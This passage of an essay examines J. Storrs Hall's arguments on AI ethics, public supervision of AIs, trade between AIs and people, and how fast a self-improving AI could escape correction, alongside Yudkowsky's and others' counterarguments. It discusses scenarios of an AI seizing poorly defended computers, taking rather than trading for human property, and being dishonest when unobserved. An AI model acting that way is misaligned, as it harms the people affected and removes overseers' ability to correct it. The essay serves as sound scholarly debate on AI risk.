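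Hall returned to the subject in a 2011 chapter, "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines", and still thought that machines with the right values could do enormous good. Anderson and Anderson placed the chapter in the last part of their collection *Machine Ethics*, among visions of the future, and his 2000 essay in the first part, on the nature of the field.

### Watching the machines

Hall relied on a machine's surroundings as well as its character. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), he expected human-level AI to appear first in corporate management and to put competition ahead of ethics, and he suggested that the legal duties of company directors might even require this. He doubted that rules would constrain such a system, because anything that learns also modifies itself. He wanted people to create surroundings in which behaving well was easier. In a foraging tribe or a Victorian small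 town, where everyone is always watching, pretending to be moral takes more effort than being moral, and pretenders risk getting caught.

Hall did not want one person or group to supervise AIs. Returning to the comparison of governments he had made in 2000, he added that governments had killed more than 200 million people in the twentieth century, mostly where an individual or a small group was in control. He thought Western democracies did better because millions of voters influence them and no single voter has much power. He proposed supervising AIs in a similar way, so that the public would not have to control each machine directly as long as the systems supervising it were accountable to the public. He accepted that government would have to become much more intelligent to do this.

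Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Joshua Fox's argument that some benevolence exists only because others can monitor, punish and reward, and that people may be unable to do any of these things to a superintelligence. Fox did not direct this argument at Hall, but it is relevant to his plan. Hall could answer that intelligent machines would do the supervising. But those machines would have to remain accountable to people, and a system able to outthink a superintelligence could probably also influence what voters want. Hall's plan therefore protects better against one bad machine among many than against machines in general drifting away from human control.

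### Trading with a stronger neighbor

Hall's clearest argument that machines would have a use for people rests on the economic law of comparative advantage. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbor Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you trade him 12 widgets for all eight. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone, so you save half an hour. Joe gets 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours, so he saves four. You both gain even though you are better at both jobs. Hall concludes that AIs will find it worthwhile to trade with people however productive the AIs become.

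The arithmetic is right, but you, the stronger party, gain only half an hour, which is worth four widgets. If you were an AI that could copy itself, a copy working in Joe's workshop for eight hours would make 64 widgets, 16 times that gain. Hall's example shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but not that it is better than taking his workshop, unless taking it would lose you more than 60 widgets a day.

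The law of comparative advantage assumes that each side keeps its own land, tools and time. Among people this is often reasonable, because one person can't be in two workshops at once. If the legal system protects Joe's property, an AI that can work in both workshops might make him richer. It could rent his workshop for 20 widgets a day and still keep 44, and Joe would have more widgets than before without working. Joe's protection therefore depends on his owning the workshop and on somebody being able to enforce that ownership. This means Hall's argument from trade relies on his other arguments about honest communities and supervision, and can't replace them.

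Yudkowsky has answered the general claim about comparative advantage, though not Hall's version of it. In *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024), he points out that the law of comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once there were cars. Nor did it ensure that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. For him, the question is whether people could use the sunlight that falls on Earth to make more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

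Peter raises a similar doubt by asking whether the Neanderthals would have survived if they had learned to trade with modern humans. He says the answer is not obvious. Hall himself mentions that our ancestors exterminated their nearest relatives as they spread across the globe.

In his 2006 article, Hall considered a world in which robots do every job. He thought people might enjoy living off the resulting wealth. He suggested asking the AIs how to share it, which would be good advice if the AIs were already fair.

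### Whether smarter means more moral

Hall is optimistic mainly because he thinks people have become better mostly by becoming smarter. Human genes have barely changed in 40,000 years, he notes, while people have gone from small warring tribes to largely peaceful societies that span a continent. He infers that better ideas explain the difference, and says AIs will consist entirely of ideas. He also argues that honesty is in one's own interest. He cites World Bank figures that put wealth per person at $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. About $353,000 of the higher figure was intangible, roughly half from education and skills and half from institutions such as the rule of law. He concludes that the smarter you are, the more likely you are to see that cheating isn't worthwhile in the long run, and to act accordingly.

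The wealth figures show that trustworthy societies are rich, but a cheat can do very well in such a society if nobody catches him. Hall also observes that criminals tend to have low IQs, but this concerns a single species, whose members mostly share the same moral instincts, and clever criminals may be harder to catch. Peter adds that the number of criminals is not all that matters, since one fairly smart criminal, such as Mao, can do so much harm.

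Muehlhauser and Helm suspect that the word "intelligence" is misleading. People associate it with good qualities and expect a more intelligent being to have more of them. AI researchers mean by it only the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment, which doesn't imply honesty or modesty. However, Muehlhauser and Helm discuss only a single powerful AI, and say that several competing ones could be even less predictable. Hall's case for honesty is mainly about machines that have to live with one another, so this argument doesn't fully rebut his case.

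Some of Hall's evidence suggests that human honesty depends on more than intelligence. He describes an experiment at Newcastle University in which people put nearly three times as much money in a coffee fund when the price list had a picture of eyes instead of flowers. He doubts that anyone consciously thought about the eyes, and concludes that simple cues switch people's honesty on and off. If he is right, people behave well partly because they feel watched. A machine without that instinct might be more consistent than people, as Hall hoped, but greater intelligence alone would not give it a reason to be honest when nobody could catch it.

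## Whether there would be time to correct mistakes

The Singularity Institute wanted an AI's goals settled first partly because people might not get a second attempt. That depends on how long a self-improving AI takes to go from roughly human ability to being too powerful to correct. Suppose its builders need a month to notice a fault in its goals and six months to fix it. If the AI takes five years, they could do this eight times. If it takes a week, everybody has to live with the goals it started with. A jump too fast for people to correct mistakes is called a hard takeoff. Hall came to think a hard takeoff was unlikely, which is partly why he did not require a finished specification.

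### Hall's warnings and his "lack of alarm"

Hall sounded worried in *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, an article for The Futurist in early 2006. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected people to pattern AI on the human brain, so that it would have human values built in. Hall agreed that this would be wise but thought it "all too likely" that a shortcut existed without that safeguard. Corporations already relied on decision software that no manager understood, and he thought it a very short step to software that made better decisions than the managers did, at least for profits.

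That March, in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, he wrote that runaway AI would quite possibly be the first of the "big" problems to arrive, because it did not require advanced nanotechnology. He estimated that a human-level AI would need between 10 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations a second, and expected $1 million to buy 1,000 trillion by 2010. A company could therefore afford the hardware and lacked only the program.

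Seven months later Hall submitted a much calmer paper, *Self-improving AI*, to the journal *Minds and Machines*. It gives several reasons for "a lack of alarm" about an AI that improves too quickly for people to control (Hall 2007). The two positions are compatible, since runaway AI could be the first big problem to arrive and still take years to get out of people's control. But Hall does not explain the change of tone.

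### Whether a mind can improve itself without limit

Hall asks whether there is a level of learning ability, which he calls universality, from which a program can go on improving itself forever. Universality is different from human-level intelligence, because people might be able to build their equals, who could build their own equals in turn, without anyone getting smarter. Many AI researchers thought unlimited self-improvement was impossible and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

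They argue first that chimpanzees can learn but will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. They add that people learn fastest in childhood and then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a preset area, and more general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which could revise its own rules for finding new ideas, was among the programs that came closest to overcoming these limits, but it eventually stopped making progress.

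There is also a theoretical objection. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but restricts what the learner can discover, so perhaps any learner fast enough to be useful must also be narrow.

Hall replies with examples of open-ended processes. Living cells copy themselves, which no factory can do. If every search of this kind eventually stopped making progress, evolution would have stalled at single-celled life. Humans have almost the same genes as chimpanzees but have spread over the whole planet, while Neanderthal technology hardly changed in 100,000 years. Hall also cites Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that finds any regularity in a string of data. No computer can perform it exactly, but he sees no barrier to better and better approximations.

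Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. A single scientist has a limited memory, may become set in his ways and eventually dies, but science as a whole has no obvious upper limit. Its members also have different biases, so when most of a field is wrong, one person's bias may happen to fit the facts, as Alfred Wegener's did with continental drift. This is a good answer to the objection about inductive bias. Hall adds that if engineers can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them.

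Hall concludes that AIs must reach the level of research scientists, and form a community, "before there is scope for unlimited feedback in self-improvement." His argument shows at most that a community would be enough, not that it is necessary. He allows that somebody might find a more elegant mechanism, and asks whether a single sped-up AI with an IQ of 140 or 200 might take off. The history of science is also a poor guide to how fast AIs could improve themselves, because scientists have improved their knowledge without being able to redesign their brains.

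### From one AI scientist to a thousand

Hall's other reasons for calm were practical. He estimated that only the ten or so largest supercomputers of the time could run a human-level AI. Automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field, so he expected the first human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than as programmers. People take years to grow up and about another decade to become expert at anything, and he expected early AI software to be slow and full of bugs. In *Beyond AI*, Hall estimated that a full decade would most likely pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and ones significantly more capable than people.

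Hall describes this period in stages. A "diahuman" AI is within the range of human ability, an "epihuman" one is above it, and a "hyperhuman" one is far above it. The first diahuman computer scientist would add just one more scientist to the field. Progress would speed up noticeably only when the AIs' total effort began to rival that of all human AI researchers. If 1,000 people do the core research, one AI scientist adds 0.1% to their effort, and AIs that do the work of 1,000 scientists double it.

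How long the decade really lasts depends on how quickly one AI scientist becomes 1,000. In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, Tim Tyler names Hall and objects that an adult researcher that can be cloned could have a greater effect than a single human. Like Hall, Tyler doubts that there will be a sudden takeoff. Hall knew that AIs could copy themselves, but he does not apply this to his stages.

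Hardware limits copying. A workshop summary from the Foresight Institute, *early retirement*, supposes that the price of a human-level AI falls from $1 million to $1,000 in ten years, halving every year. A laboratory that can afford one AI scientist at the start could then afford two after a year and about 1,000 after ten, which would fit Hall's decade. But a company with $1 billion to spend could have 1,000 AIs at the original price as soon as it could get the machines.

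Today the wait could be even shorter, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just trained its first AI scientist already has enough hardware to run a great many copies.

Hall's own argument, though, implies a drawback to copying. Scientists overcome one another's biases because they differ, but 1,000 copies of one AI all start with the same biases, so they might do 1,000 times as much work and still miss the same things.

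Hall also made an economic argument in a talk called "Engineering Utopia" at the AGI-08 workshop. As Tyler reports it, an AI would have to earn a living and could invest only a small share of its resources in improving itself. It would also do better to buy chips from Intel than to design its own. Tyler replies that a small share of a superintelligent AI's income could still pay for an enormous amount of research.

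### Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky argued for a hard takeoff in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, and again in a 2013 report. He did not answer Hall by name in either. The debate was published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's view in it is closer to Hall's. Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help them build better tools. The team was years ahead of everyone else but came nowhere near taking over the world. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

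Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because Engelbart's team still had ordinary human brains, whereas an AI that improves itself also improves what makes the next improvement. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If researchers of constant ability improve an AI by *m* units a year, its ability *y* after *t* years is *mt*. If the AI does the work and its rate of improvement is proportional to its ability, then *dy/dt* = *my*, and ability grows exponentially, as *e^(mt)*. He expected such a process either to peter out or to accelerate very rapidly (go "FOOM"), and thought only an unlikely coincidence would keep it at a pace that suited humans.

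The equation doesn't require this choice, because *m* can have any value, as a reader pointed out below the post. If it is 0.07 a year, ability takes about ten years to double. But with stronger feedback, improvement could start slowly and still take people by surprise. Suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of ability, so that *dy/dt* = 0.1*y*². Starting from 1, the AI needs five years to double its ability and nine to multiply it by ten, but then less than eleven months to go from ten to 100. No real system could follow this formula for long, since it gives infinite ability after ten years. Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff.

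He also described how an AI might suddenly gain resources. In his example, an AI running on 1,000 processors calculates that its planned changes will take 50 years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet, or rents a bigger cluster. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the job now takes five years, and every later improvement benefits from the extra hardware. Hall had doubted in his book that one network of hijacked computers could collect even 1% of the Internet's processing power, and thought that slow connections would hold it back. Slow connections are less of an obstacle for an AI that can rent a data center.

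Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the first nuclear reactor to explain why delays matter. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that can improve itself by rewriting its code benefits at once, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait. Most of Hall's practical reasons for calm are delays of this kind, so they would protect people only as long as an AI could not find a way around them.

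The report also questions whether counting scientists is a good way to measure research. Yudkowsky thought that adding people to a field speeds it up very little, partly because each person has to learn everything from the beginning and can share ideas only through words. His example was a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the game much weaker evidence. If he is right, 1,000 AI scientists working like humans would not double the speed of science, but one mind using all their hardware might do much better.

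Yudkowsky did not think an AI had to be as good as a human scientist to start a takeoff. It might think of worse improvements than a programmer would but try many more of them. But he admitted that AIs might need people to keep improving them until they could do computer science as well as people can, which is close to Hall's view. He was very unsure how long an AI would take to become superintelligent once a takeoff began, and mentioned times ranging from seconds to years.

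Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, considered a community of AIs similar to Hall's but reached the opposite conclusion. She argued that a large population of sped-up AIs might go through a rapid cascade of improvements. Hall's condition therefore slows a takeoff only if the community takes a long time to assemble. Paul Christiano, a later defender of gradual progress, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which names him as Hanson's successor in this debate.

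### The record by late 2026

Hall was wrong about which jobs AI would do first. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. But he was right that the first acceleration would come from the money and talent that a breakthrough attracted, as happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

No small project has suddenly overtaken everyone else. The strongest models come from large companies that spend heavily on computing and release improved versions every few months. This counts against the idea that one team with a clever algorithm would do so. It is weaker evidence about what happens once AIs can do most AI research themselves, which is when Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff.

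Something like Hall's community of AIs already exists. AI companies now run large teams of agents (AIs that carry out tasks on their own). Some of these teams' clearest successes have been in mathematics, but Yudkowsky had singled out mathematics as a field limited only by the speed of thought. AI research also needs experiments, which take time on expensive computers.

The amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If programming took a third of a researcher's time and AI did all of it instantly, the research would go only 1.5 times as fast, because the researcher would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

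Tests of the models themselves show fast progress, but rising scores don't show how much of it came from AI's contribution to the research and how much from more money and chips.

Hall's estimate of a decade is hard to check because people disagree about when self-improvement begins. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term even for stages in which humans still do almost all the work, and by that definition it began years ago. Hall meant general AIs that could improve themselves. If the first of these appeared in 2025 or 2026, most of his decade is still to come, yet AIs have already solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for generations. Ten years therefore looks too long, at least in mathematics. People may still get several chances to correct an AI's goals, but probably fewer than Hall expected.
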